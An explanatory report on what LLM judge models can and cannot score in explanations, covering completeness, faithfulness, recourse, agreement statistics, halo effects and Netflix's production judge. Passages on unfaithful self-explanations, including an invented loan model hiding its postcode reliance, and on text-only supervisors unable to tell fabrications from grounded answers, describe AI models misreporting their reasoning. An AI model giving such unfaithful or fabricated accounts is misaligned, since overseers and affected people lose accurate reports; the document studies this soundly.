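# Which properties of an explanation a judge model can score and which it cannot

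## What a judge model reads, and what an explanation can get right or wrong

A judge model is a language model, or a reward model (a model trained to score responses), that reads text and returns a score or a verdict. Developers use the scores to compare models, pick the best of several drafts and train new models. Researchers and companies use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because language models now write far more than people can check. Much of this text is explanation, such as a chatbot's reasons for its answer, an agency's reasons for refusing a benefit, or a tutor's account of why the sky is blue.

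An explanation can be good in some ways and bad in others. It can be well written but cite a rule that does not exist. It can also be true in every sentence and persuade every reader, even though the model reached its answer on quite different grounds. A single overall grade doesn't show which of these qualities the judge has detected. For some of them, the explanation alone doesn't give a judge enough information, so it matters a great deal what else the judge reads.

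### What goes in and what comes out

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge as a function with four inputs: the type of evaluation (score one item, compare two, or rank a list), the criteria, the item itself and an optional reference. The judge returns a result, sometimes with an explanation of that result and feedback on how to improve the item. When the item is an explanation, the judge normally also reads the question and the explained model's answer. The explained model is the model or rule system whose answer or decision the explanation is about.

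The criteria are usually a few lines of instructions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, had two language models rate explanations of a flower classifier's decisions on five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was "This explanation seems complete enough to support my decision-making process"; another was about trust. The prompt in *FaithLens* (2025) calls for scores on readability, helpfulness and informativeness, and the one in *iFlip* (2026) for scores on completeness and feasibility. None of these prompts lists what a complete explanation would contain, so the judge can only rate whether the explanation seems complete, which is how Wang and colleagues worded their statement.

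Giving a judge a reference answer changes its task. In the standard set-up that *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes, the judge receives a question, a correct answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is right according to the reference. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) prints two versions of one grader's instructions. The grader rates how consistent the candidate is with the correct answer when the instructions include one, and how truthful the candidate is when they don't. The two prompts look similar, but the first calls for a comparison of two texts, while for the second the judge has to rely on what it learned in training to determine what is true.

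Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, give two practical reasons for evaluating without references. References are expensive to write, and for open-ended tasks such as dialogue it is not even clear how to write one. But Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, showed that a reference-free metric amounts to one generation model grading another, with a bias towards models like itself. They recommended using such metrics for diagnosis, not for measuring progress.

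Li and colleagues use "reference-free" even for a judge that checks a text against its source. A stricter definition is more useful for explanations: a reference-free judge sees the question but has no correct answer, source document or ready-made good explanation to compare against. If the question includes a set of rules and the facts of a case, the judge can read those too, but nobody has marked which rules and facts the explanation ought to mention.

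### Kinds of explanation

A self-explanation is a model's explanation of its own answer, which makes it a claim about the model itself. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, describe several forms: a written chain of thought, a list of the input words that mattered most, and a statement of what change to the input would have changed the answer.

A justification of a decision under written rules is a statement about the case. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such decisions, gives an example in which two chains of thought both correctly reject a claim. One bases the rejection on a missed deadline, although a valid waiver had excused the delay. The other accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy does not cover it. Only the second is a good justification, and a reader can tell this from the rules and the facts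 without knowing anything about the model that wrote it.

Other explanations are about facts in the world. For example, one might explain that the sky is blue because air scatters short wavelengths of light more than long ones. Whether that is correct depends only on how air scatters light, not on the writer or any rulebook.

One text can be more than one kind of explanation. A model that decides a case under written rules and then gives its reasons has produced both a justification and a self-explanation. The text can succeed as a justification and fail as a self-explanation, which is why Zhao and colleagues separate the support that a response states from the factors that caused it.

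### A loan letter, property by property

Take an invented case. A lender has a language model read each mortgage application against the lender's written policy, make the decision and write the letter. A simple program then re-checks every approval against the same policy, so nobody who breaks a rule gets a loan. One applicant receives this:

> We have declined your application. Your monthly debt payments come to 48% of your income, and section 4 of our lending policy sets a limit of 43%. Once you have paid down enough debt to meet the limit, you are welcome to apply again.

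The policy and the file contain information that is not in the letter. Section 4 lifts the limit for applicants with a guarantor, and this applicant has none. Section 6 requires a deposit of 10% of the price, and this applicant has saved 5%. The model also has a fault that nobody at the lender has noticed. With a different postcode on the file and nothing else changed, the model would have approved the loan, and the program would have blocked it.

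Fluency is whether the sentences read naturally, coherence is whether they fit together without contradiction, and step validity is whether each step follows from what came before it. The letter does well on all three. It names a limit of 43, gives a figure of 48, and concludes that the applicant fails the limit. A judge can score these properties with only the letter and the ability to compare the two numbers.

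An explanation is complete if it states every reason the conclusion needs. Under section 4, a high debt ratio bars a loan only when there is no guarantor. The letter doesn't mention guarantors, so it is incomplete, although nothing in it is false. Zhao and colleagues say in their definition that a justification can be incomplete "even when every stated step is correct". To notice the gap, a judge needs the case file, here the policy and the application.

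An explanation has source support if the source it cites exists and contains what the explanation attributes to it. The letter passes because Section 4 exists and sets a limit of 43%. The letter's 48% also matches the file, but both could be wrong, because a credit bureau can mix up two people's debts. Someone would have to look outside the file to find out. The discussion below assumes the 48% is correct.

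An explanation of a denial has recourse validity if changing the facts it cites could reverse the denial. The explanation here lacks it, because if the applicant uses their savings to pay off debt and reapplies, the lender turns them down over the deposit. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) defines the property and gives a real example from the rules for US public housing, where a family can have too many assets and also own a home that disqualifies it. Such advice is tested by what happens to the person who follows it, though a program can work out the result in advance if the rules are exact and the file is complete. Arunkumar's definition is also lenient, since it requires only that some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation never suggests that change.

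A reader may want to use an explanation to predict what the model will do, rather than to decide how to act. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) defines simulatability as the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on inputs the observer has not seen. The letter would do badly on this measure too, because someone who relied on it would wrongly expect the model to refuse an identical applicant from another postcode.

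The remaining property is faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation reports what influenced the explained model's answer. The letter is unfaithful because it omits the postcode, which did influence the answer. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful chains of thought, treats faithfulness as a yes-or-no fact about the model, the question and the explanation together, namely whether the computation that the text describes caused the answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers approximate it, for instance by planting a decisive hint in the question and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

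| Where the deciding information lies | Properties | What a judge would need | The loan letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the text | Fluency, coherence, step validity | The explanation | Passes |
| In the case file | Completeness | The rules and the facts of the case | Fails: no mention of a guarantor |
| In the world | Correctness of cited facts, source support | The cited source, or a record of the facts | Passes |
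| In the reader's later success | Recourse validity, simulatability | The result of acting or predicting, or a way to compute it | Fails: the deposit still bars the loan |
| Inside the explained model | Faithfulness | Experiments on the model, or access to its internals | Fails: the postcode mattered |

The boundaries are somewhat blurred. A cited policy is part of the case file if somebody has attached it, and part of the world otherwise. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that any explanation short enough to read only approximates what the model did. They conclude that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and that researchers should instead measure how faithful an explanation is.

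The table deliberately omits plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to its reader and so depends on the reader as much as on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), building on earlier definitions, insisted on separating plausibility from faithfulness when many papers conflated the two. They also explained that a reader's opinion cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one. A reader's approval measures plausibility instead. Agarwal and colleagues restated the distinction for language models, which are very good at producing plausible explanations of themselves, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats evaluating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument was about human readers, but it also applies to a judge model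 that sees only what a human reader would see.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

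### How to measure a judge

To test a judge on one of these properties, researchers need explanations that they have already labeled for that property by other means, such as a program that applies the rules, a planted hint, or a panel of experts. They then compare the judge's scores with those labels.

The most common summary is AUROC, the chance that the judge scores a random good case above a random bad one, with ties counting as half. Ten complete letters and ten incomplete ones make 100 pairs, and a judge that scores the complete letter higher in 68 of them has an AUROC of 0.68. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Below 0.5, the judge tends to score bad cases above good ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36 for separating accurate responses from fabricated ones by the models' stated confidence, because confidence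 was highest on the fabrications.

AUROC measures how well a judge's scores order cases, regardless of the threshold between pass and fail. A judge that gives every complete letter a 5 and every incomplete one a 4 has a perfect AUROC, but a user who accepts anything scoring 4 or more will accept every letter. The false positive rate, which is the share of negative cases that the judge wrongly labels positive, shows this problem if "positive" means that the letter is complete. The meaning of the rate depends on that definition, because a false positive is then an incomplete letter that was accepted, whereas if "positive" means that the letter has a flaw, it is a good letter that the judge wrongly flagged.

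Some studies report how often two raters agree. Raw agreement flatters raters who nearly always give the same verdict. If a judge and a human each pass 90% of explanations, they will agree on 82% of them even if they decide independently (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of 0.02/0.18, or 0.11. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and can be used with more than two raters and with missing labels. When Zhao and colleagues checked their automatic completeness labels by hand, agreement was also about 84%, but alpha was 0.687 because the verdicts were much less lopsided. Arunkumar's human and automatic verdicts on recourse agreed on 95% of items, with a kappa of 0.91.

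### Why the text may not be enough

Suppose a second lender runs a model without the fault. This model's answer depends on the debt ratio, and the postcode has no effect. Given the same applicant, it writes an identical letter. The letter describes the second lender's decision faithfully, but not the first's. A judge that reads only the letter has to give both the same score (or the same spread of scores, if it samples its verdicts). Any verdict is therefore wrong for one of the two lenders. A more capable judge would have the same problem, because the letters are identical.

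Real models write a range of letters, so the general argument is about how often each text turns up:

1. Fix a property. Call P the distribution of texts that models produce when the property holds, and Q the distribution when it fails.
2. A judge with a pass mark lets through some set of texts. Its hit rate is the probability of that set under P. Its false alarm rate, which is the false positive rate with "the property holds" as positive, is the probability of the same set under Q.
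3. Let d be the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any set of texts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap.
4. The gap between hit rate and false alarm rate therefore cannot exceed d, for any judge and any pass mark. The best possible judge, which passes exactly those texts that are likelier under P than under Q, reaches it.

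Statisticians know this as Le Cam's lemma. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use it for a different problem, telling machine-written text from human text, and they credit the limit on AUROC that follows from it to Sadasivan and colleagues. The hit rate is at most the false alarm rate plus d, and never more than 1. The area under that line is the ceiling:

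AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − d)² / 2

For d = 0.2 this gives 1 − 0.64/2 = 0.68. Suppose a fifth of faithful letters contain a phrase that unfaithful ones never contain, a fifth of unfaithful letters contain a phrase that faithful ones never contain, and the rest are indistinguishable. If one letter of each sort is drawn, the probability that neither contains such a phrase is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and in those pairs the judge must guess and is right half the time. In the other 36% of pairs it is always right, so its overall accuracy is 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68. At d = 0 the ceiling is 0.5.

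How much this matters depends on the size of d, which we cannot deduce by logic alone. Mason and Anand prove that a supervisor who sees only text and lacks the resources to check a claim cannot distinguish a grounded answer from a plausible fabrication, however large the model. Their proof assumes that the supervisor sees the same thing in both cases. In their experiments, however, fabrications were longer, and combinations of text features distinguished them from grounded answers with an AUROC of up to 0.70. The text therefore gave some evidence of fabrication, but not much. By the formula, a judge can reach 0.70 only if d is at least 0.23. The model's internal uncertainty about each next word did a little better, with an AUROC of 0.757.

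Sometimes the text of an explanation shows that it is unfaithful. In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé show GPT-4 using the same evidence, that a hotel review contains a lot of positive language, to argue both that the review is genuine and that it is fake. An explanation that supports an answer and its opposite equally well cannot be the reason for either. But passing this check proves little, since the loan letter supports a refusal and not an approval, and it is still unfaithful.

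The limit applies to everything the judge reads, so the way around it is to show the judge more. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the answer at once, because one of them listed a price per square foot. Kumar and colleagues cite the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which processing cannot recover a distinction that the input has lost.

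A judge can use its own knowledge to spot some errors without a source. For example, if it has been trained on enough geography, it can tell when an explanation names the wrong capital of France. The limit applies when the same words are true in one case and false in another, as with statements about an applicant's debts or a model's reasons. Reading many texts from one source can also help. If a lender's letters were either all faithful or all unfaithful, and the giveaways above appeared independently in each letter, reading ten letters would raise d from 0.2 to 0.89. If d is exactly 0, reading more letters does not raise it.

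### Three reasons for failure

A judge model may score a property badly because it lacks the necessary information, because it is too weak to use the information it has, or because its instructions ask the wrong question. A poor AUROC looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. The first case calls for giving the judge more information, the second for using a better judge, and the third for rewriting the instructions.

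Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of missing information by testing three judges, whose prices differed by up to a factor of 17, with and without the source material. On one benchmark, the worst judge with the source did better than the best judge without it. Their balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on flawed items and accuracy on sound items, where 0.5 is chance) were 0.775 and 0.587.

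Arunkumar's test shows that a judge can fail because it is weak or because it is asked the wrong question. Three judges read the same cases and explanations of denials, and rated, among other things, whether the stated reasons were true and whether acting on them would get the request allowed. The ratings of truth were nearly useless for picking out the explanations that offered a way to reverse the denial, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62. Even perfect ratings of truth would not have been enough, because a true reason may still be no help. On the second question, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97, while Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, reached only 0.67.

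## How to test whether a score measures the property it is named after

A judge model will return a completeness score whenever a prompt asks for one, even if it has read nothing that could reveal a gap. The score's name comes from the prompt, so a score called "completeness" could mostly reflect length, confident phrasing or the general quality of the prose. To find out, a researcher has to change how complete an explanation is and check whether the score changes, then change something else, such as length, while keeping completeness fixed and check whether the score stays the same.

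### Two kinds of edit

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, test a judge by editing a text and comparing the judge's verdicts before and after. They measure both whether the verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged and whether it changes when the correct verdict does.

S (invariance) = the share of property-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

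R (sensitivity) = the share of property-changing edits after which the verdict changes

The loan letter was incomplete because it did not mention that the applicant had no guarantor. Making the opening sentence more formal leaves the letter just as incomplete. Adding "and you have no guarantor" supplies the missing reason, so a completeness judge that failed the letter should now pass it. If the judge were scoring tone instead, the formal opening would be a property-changing edit. The size of an edit does not show whether it changes the property, since replacing "some" with "all" can make a claim false when a thorough rewording would not.

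A judge that gives every text the same score has an S of 1 and an R of 0. A judge that reverses its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination in between is also possible, so neither score limits the other. Averaging the two doesn't help, because both of these useless judges average 0.5, as does a judge that tosses a coin. A better check is to compare R with 1 − S. If they are equal, the judge changes its verdict as often after irrelevant edits as after relevant ones.

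The same test works for changes outside the text. Suppose a researcher keeps the loan letter word for word but swaps in a policy whose section 4 makes no exception for guarantors, so the letter is now complete. A judge that reads only the letter has to return the same verdict, so its R for such changes is 0. The two lenders with identical letters provide the same kind of test for faithfulness.

### What seven judges noticed

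Chen and colleagues tested one property, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. A claim can do this by covering more cases or by saying something stronger about the same cases. If the evidence supports saying that a method may improve performance in one river basin, "may improve performance in all basins" covers too many cases, and "substantially improves performance in this basin" is too strong.

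One family of models wrote the edits, and another checked that each edit changed only what it was meant to change. Three human annotators then read each pair of sentences beside the evidence, without knowing which was the original, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. If a model had made that decision, the test could have missed any blind spot it shared with the judges. The annotators labeled 478 pairs, and any two annotators agreed 85% of the time on average. Chen and colleagues kept 246 property-changing pairs and 96 property-preserving ones across four domains, and gave them to seven judges from a third group of model families.

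The annotators also found that the model meant to pad sentences with harmless filler had used phrases such as "in practice", which themselves assert something. Even after a filter removed these phrases, the annotators disagreed too often about the two kinds of edit that lengthen a sentence, so Chen and colleagues dropped both. Their S therefore covers formatting, formality and word order but not length, even though length bias is one of the best-documented biases of judges.

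A judge's pass mark also affects both numbers. If few edits can move a text across it, S rises and R falls. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a grade and set the pass marks themselves, so that S was at least 0.90 for every judge. The judges then averaged an S of 0.945 and an R of 0.319, meaning that they changed their verdict after about 5% of the edits that should have made no difference and only 32% of the edits that should have made one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093.

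All seven were small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better. In some of the misses, the judge may have lowered its grade, but not by enough to cross the cut-off. Even with these caveats, the usual inference from stability to quality fails, since Llama 4 Scout had one of the highest values of S.

The judges were better at noticing broader claims (R = 0.383) than firmer ones (R = 0.262). All seven showed this difference, though for one it was only 0.003.

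| Edit | Effect on the claim | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Covers more | 0.445 |
| Extend to a neighboring domain | Covers more | 0.445 |
| Turn one observation into a standing fact | Covers more | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | Covers more | 0.299 |
| Drop the conditions of the observation | Commits harder | 0.379 |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Commits harder | 0.235 |
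| Remove a hedge ("may") | Commits harder | 0.210 |

The two groups overlap, since the judges caught a dropped condition more often than a widened population. After seeing the results, Chen and colleagues also found another grouping of the edits that fits slightly better. The individual rows are probably more useful than the two averages. A judge that misses four in five removed hedges is a poor check on an explanation that turns "this may have contributed" into "this was the reason".

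### Why agreement with human labels can mislead

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with existing human labels. This works only if a judge must assess the property to reproduce the labels. Chen and colleagues checked five public label sets with deliberately crude predictors. One used only the length of a response, another counted features such as punctuation and hedging words, and a third used short sequences of letters.

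In four of the sets, each label marks which of two responses is better. The crude predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of these labels, where guessing gives 50%. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for MT-Bench, whose labels are votes by human readers. Another set, RewardBench, keeps the better response no longer than the worse one to try to remove the advantage of long answers, so always choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. The fifth set has ratings of single responses, and the predictors did little better than chance on it.

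Agreement with such labels cannot rule out that a judge relies on length or punctuation, though none of this proves that judges do. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how much better people do than the best crude predictor. If people match a set's labels 80% of the time and the crude predictor matches them 67% of the time, a judge can demonstrate understanding only within the 13 percentage points between them. In the worst case they report, the crude predictor was right 99.6% of the time on a set of scientific claims whose labels came from the way each text was generated.

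Agreement statistics can also hide differences in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, all the judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56), but their averages differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. An essay could therefore pass a fixed mark with one judge and fail with another. Averaging repeated scores from one judge made them more stable but not more accurate. Adjusting each judge against 30 to 100 essays scored by people removed most of the error that could be removed.

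Human raters may also lack the information they need. A person and a judge who see the loan letter without the policy will probably agree, wrongly, that it is complete. Adding more raters would not help, because they would lack the policy too. Human ratings of faithfulness have the same weakness, and edit tests can have it too. The labels in Chen and colleagues' test are meaningful because the annotators had the evidence.

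### When one score leaks into another

People often prompt a judge model for several scores at once, and one general impression can then influence all of them. Psychologists documented this halo effect in human raters long before language models existed. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of judge models, describes it as a failure of discriminant validity, meaning that a score for one property does not stay separate from the scores for others.

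*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in GPT-3.5's scores for the fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency of summaries. The four scores tended to rise and fall together much more than human experts' scores did. GPT-3.5's score on one criterion could match the experts' ratings of a different criterion better than their ratings of the same one.

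Hu and colleagues wrote 18 kinds of edit, each designed to damage one quality of a text, and applied them to 1,000 texts. Misspelled words, for example, should lower a grammar score but not a score for whether the text contradicts its source. Each edit therefore tests whether the score for the targeted quality falls (sensitivity) and whether the scores for unrelated qualities stay the same (invariance). Even GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, confused the qualities. Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured the sensitivity of judges before, but Hu and colleagues' test came close to doing so.

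Sunkavalli measured the halo effect in newer models using students' Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian exam that awards separate marks for five skills. The measure was how closely a judge's five marks moved together after accounting for the essay's overall quality and the judge's strictness. Asking for each mark in a separate call halved the effect. A first comparison suggested that the judges' halo effect was at least as strong as that of trained human raters, but a closer comparison on the same essays found no credible evidence that it was stronger.

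Scores for different properties can correlate without being wrong, since people who write clearly often argue well too. Targeted edits are therefore more informative than correlations. If an edit changes only the spelling, a lower score for completeness is an error.

Some developers already ask the judge about one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method, citing the halo effect. According to a summary on daily.dev, Netflix found in earlier work on show synopses that prompts covering several criteria made its judge less accurate. Separate calls cost more and only partly solve the problem, because the judge still reads the whole text each time and a fluent style can influence it.

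### How the number of rules changes the verdict

A judge's verdict on one rule can also depend on how many other rules are in the prompt. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations between users and AI models, using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. The judges checked each conversation against the whole list, and also against each rule in a separate call. A conversation that breaks any rule breaks the list, so Liao and colleagues counted a judge as inconsistent whenever its verdict on the list differed from what its separate verdicts implied.

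In one example on Liao and colleagues' project page, a model tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when its prompt contained only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when the prompt contained all 57 rules. In another, a model urges a slightly drunk passenger to take over from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this violated the rule against encouraging illicit behavior when it saw only that rule, but judged it safe when it saw the full list.

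Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of that rise could occur even if the judge read each rule the same way in both cases, because a longer list gives it more chances to make an error that produces a contradiction. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of its checks, at random, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 4% of conversations with two rules and 68% with 57 (1 − 0.98^57).

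But random errors don't explain the results for individual rules. Liao and colleagues compared how often a judge found a rule violated when it saw the rule alone and when it saw the full list. With the full list, the rate changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and nearly always fell. The judges were good at combining the verdicts they gave within a single call, so the difference must come from how they applied each rule.

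Liao and colleagues had no correct verdicts to compare with, so it is harder to establish whether the judges became too lenient. Many of the largest shifts were on rules of style such as "Be creative". A judge that sees only this rule may wrongly fault a plain answer to a plain question, and seeing the other rules may correct that. This justification is less convincing for rules meant to be absolute, such as the one on preventing imminent harm, which the judges also applied more leniently.

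Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B to make its verdicts on the list match its separate verdicts, which cut its inconsistency on new conversations from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to state which ones take priority also helped. Consistency has the same weakness as invariance, because a judge that never finds a violation is perfectly consistent. Liao and colleagues checked for this, and the trained judge still gave a mixture of verdicts.

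Most prompts for grading explanations have only a few criteria, so the results for short lists are more relevant. But scores for the same criterion may not be comparable between a short prompt and a longer one. The format of the question also matters. In *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), the scores that Llama-3.1-70B gave to two answers conflicted with its direct choice between them in 23% of cases.

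### A judge in production at Netflix

Netflix has tested short explanations of why it recommends a title, such as one that calls a film a funny, heartfelt holiday romance much like *My Secret Santa*. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company checks them. During the tests, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, too many for people to read. Three judge models, one for each essential criterion, determined which explanations members could see. Netflix keeps the exact criteria secret.

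The judges read the explanation and information about the titles it mentions, which lets them check whether the film is a holiday romance. They get no information about how the recommendation system chose the film, so they cannot tell whether the similarity affected the choice.

Netflix began with about 900 explanations that people had labeled as pass or fail, including difficult cases that its writers invented. Failures are much rarer in normal use, but they made up slightly more than half of this set, so a judge could not do well by passing everything. Kong and colleagues separately measured how many bad explanations a judge rejected and how many good ones it passed, and gave the first figure three times the weight of the second.

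The raters also wrote a reason for every failure, and Netflix used these to check whether its judges rejected explanations for the right reason. Suppose a rater rejects an explanation because it calls a tragedy funny, while the judge rejects it for being vague. The verdicts agree, but the judge has missed the mistake. This matters because the model that wrote the explanation receives the judge's reason as an instruction for its next draft, so it would add detail and keep the word "funny". Netflix drops an explanation after three failed revisions.

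Another language model compares the judge's reasons with the raters' reasons. On 300 pairs of reasons, its verdict on whether they matched was the same as that of trained raters 98.6% of the time. Comparing two reasons is easier than judging an explanation, and Kong and colleagues warn against reading this figure as the judges' accuracy.

Kong and colleagues tested a method in which another model rewrites a judge's instructions when the judge gives a wrong verdict, or a right one for the wrong reason. They compared it with a version that corrected only wrong verdicts. On one criterion, correcting only verdicts made the judge worse in every round, while correcting the reasons too made it better. On another, neither method made much difference because the original instructions were already so good.

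Every week, at least three people rate each of about 300 new explanations, and the majority verdict counts as correct. Netflix then scores the judge and each rater against that majority. An alert goes off if the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater, so the judge isn't penalized for a week in which people also struggled. But the threshold can be much lower when raters' scores differ widely. If three raters caught 95%, 90% and 80% of the bad explanations, the judge would need to catch only about 73% to avoid an alert. No alert went off during the five-week trial, so Netflix has yet to test its automatic response to one in live use.

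The weekly reviews also turned up problems that the agreement figures did not show. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of the blog post that Netflix published on October 14, 2026, mentions explanations that met a criterion with a single empty adjective such as "exciting", and others that met every essential criterion but were still confusing. Raters and judges work from the same guidelines, so they can agree perfectly about an explanation that the guidelines should have ruled out. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts rewrite the guidelines for both raters and judges.

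The trial covered tens of millions of people and compared members who saw explanations with members who saw none. Those who saw explanations watched 0.2% more content that was new to them, and 0.3% more of their sessions ended in a successful play. These results suggest that the explanations were slightly useful, but they do not show how much the judges contributed. To measure that, Netflix would have needed a third group that saw explanations no judge had filtered.

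## Fluency, coherence and whether each step follows

A judge model can score fluency, coherence and step validity from the explanation alone, so the main limit is the model's ability. It can spot clumsy wording in a single sentence and a contradiction by comparing two. Step validity can be the hardest to score, because the judge may miss an invalid step until it works through the reasoning itself.

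### Fluency and clarity

Researchers can measure fluency without asking a judge for a score. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for a text of n words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log p(word | earlier words))

If every word had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. A lower number means more predictable text, which is usually more fluent. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) uses perplexity to measure the fluency of counterfactual examples, which are inputs that a model has edited to change its own answer. However, this measure rates a string of clichés as more fluent than a fresh, well-written sentence, because the clichés are more predictable.

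Clarity depends partly on the reader, so it makes sense to compare a judge model's ratings with people's. In the flower study by Wang and colleagues, 38 people and two judges, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model, rated explanations of how a classifier had labeled six irises. The explanation was either a table showing how much each measurement had mattered or examples of similar flowers from the training data. A third condition gave no explanation.

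The judges came closest to people on the statement "I understand this explanation", which depends most on the text. It was the only one of the questionnaire's five statements on which neither judge's average rating differed significantly from people's for either kind of explanation. On each of the other four (satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trust), Mistral's average differed significantly from people's for the table, and GPT-4o's did for the similar flowers.

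This is weak evidence of agreement, though. Two groups can have the same average rating and still disagree about every explanation. The 38 responses from each model were also repeat runs of one model, which is different from asking 38 people. GPT-4o's runs were nearly identical. The F statistic, which compares the differences between the three conditions with the spread within each one, was 5,385 for GPT-4o's understandability ratings and 23 for people's. GPT-4o also differed from people when there was no explanation, but the instructions required a score from 1 to 5 even then, and it isn't clear what that score would mean.

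### Coherence

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues directly compared judge models with people on coherence. They were testing whether quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely, makes its self-explanations worse. They had 12 versions of Qwen2.5 (three sizes, each in its original form and three quantized forms) explain whether one sentence follows from another. Forty-eight native English speakers and three judge models rated the explanations for coherence and trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

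People's average coherence scores for the 12 versions ranged from 2.47 to 3.71. The judges' averages ranged from 3.73 to 5.00, all above the highest average from people. DeepSeek-R1 gave every explanation from seven of the versions the top score of 5, so its scores can't show which of those seven is best.

The judges agreed fairly well on coherence, with correlations between about 0.7 and 0.9. On trustworthiness, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B agreed strongly, but Gemma3-27B's scores were unrelated to theirs. None of the judges' scores correlated significantly with people's. For coherence, the highest correlation with people's scores was 0.498, from GPT-OSS-120B.

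With only 12 versions, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval around 0.498 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong or absent. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B gave their lowest coherence score to the same version as people did, but DeepSeek-R1 also gave a perfect 5.00 to the version that people ranked second-lowest.

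Wang, Feldhus and colleagues suggest that the differences between versions were subtle and the judges may have relied on surface features such as fluency and length. If so, the judges' agreement with each other could come from a shared bias. The instructions may also have contributed, since they defined a coherent explanation as one that is sensible and clear and that "effectively captures the rationale". Whether an explanation captures the rationale depends on why the model gave its answer, which neither a person nor a judge model can determine from the text.

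Bunched scores can't be the whole problem, because the judges also disagreed where their scores were spread out. For the counterfactual examples, their average coherence scores ranged from 2.5 to 4.1, but DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS-120B's scores were unrelated. DeepSeek-R1 gave its highest average, 4.13, to a version that people scored at 2.61, their second-lowest.

A narrower question makes coherence easier to judge. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026), models had to explain how two seemingly contradictory statements could both be true. For example, Cassie might hate coffee but buy it every day because fetching it for her coworkers is her job. An explanation succeeded if it was both coherent, meaning it did not contradict the first statement, and effective, meaning that it and the first statement together made the second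 likely. The judge, Gemma-4-31B, therefore only had to decide whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

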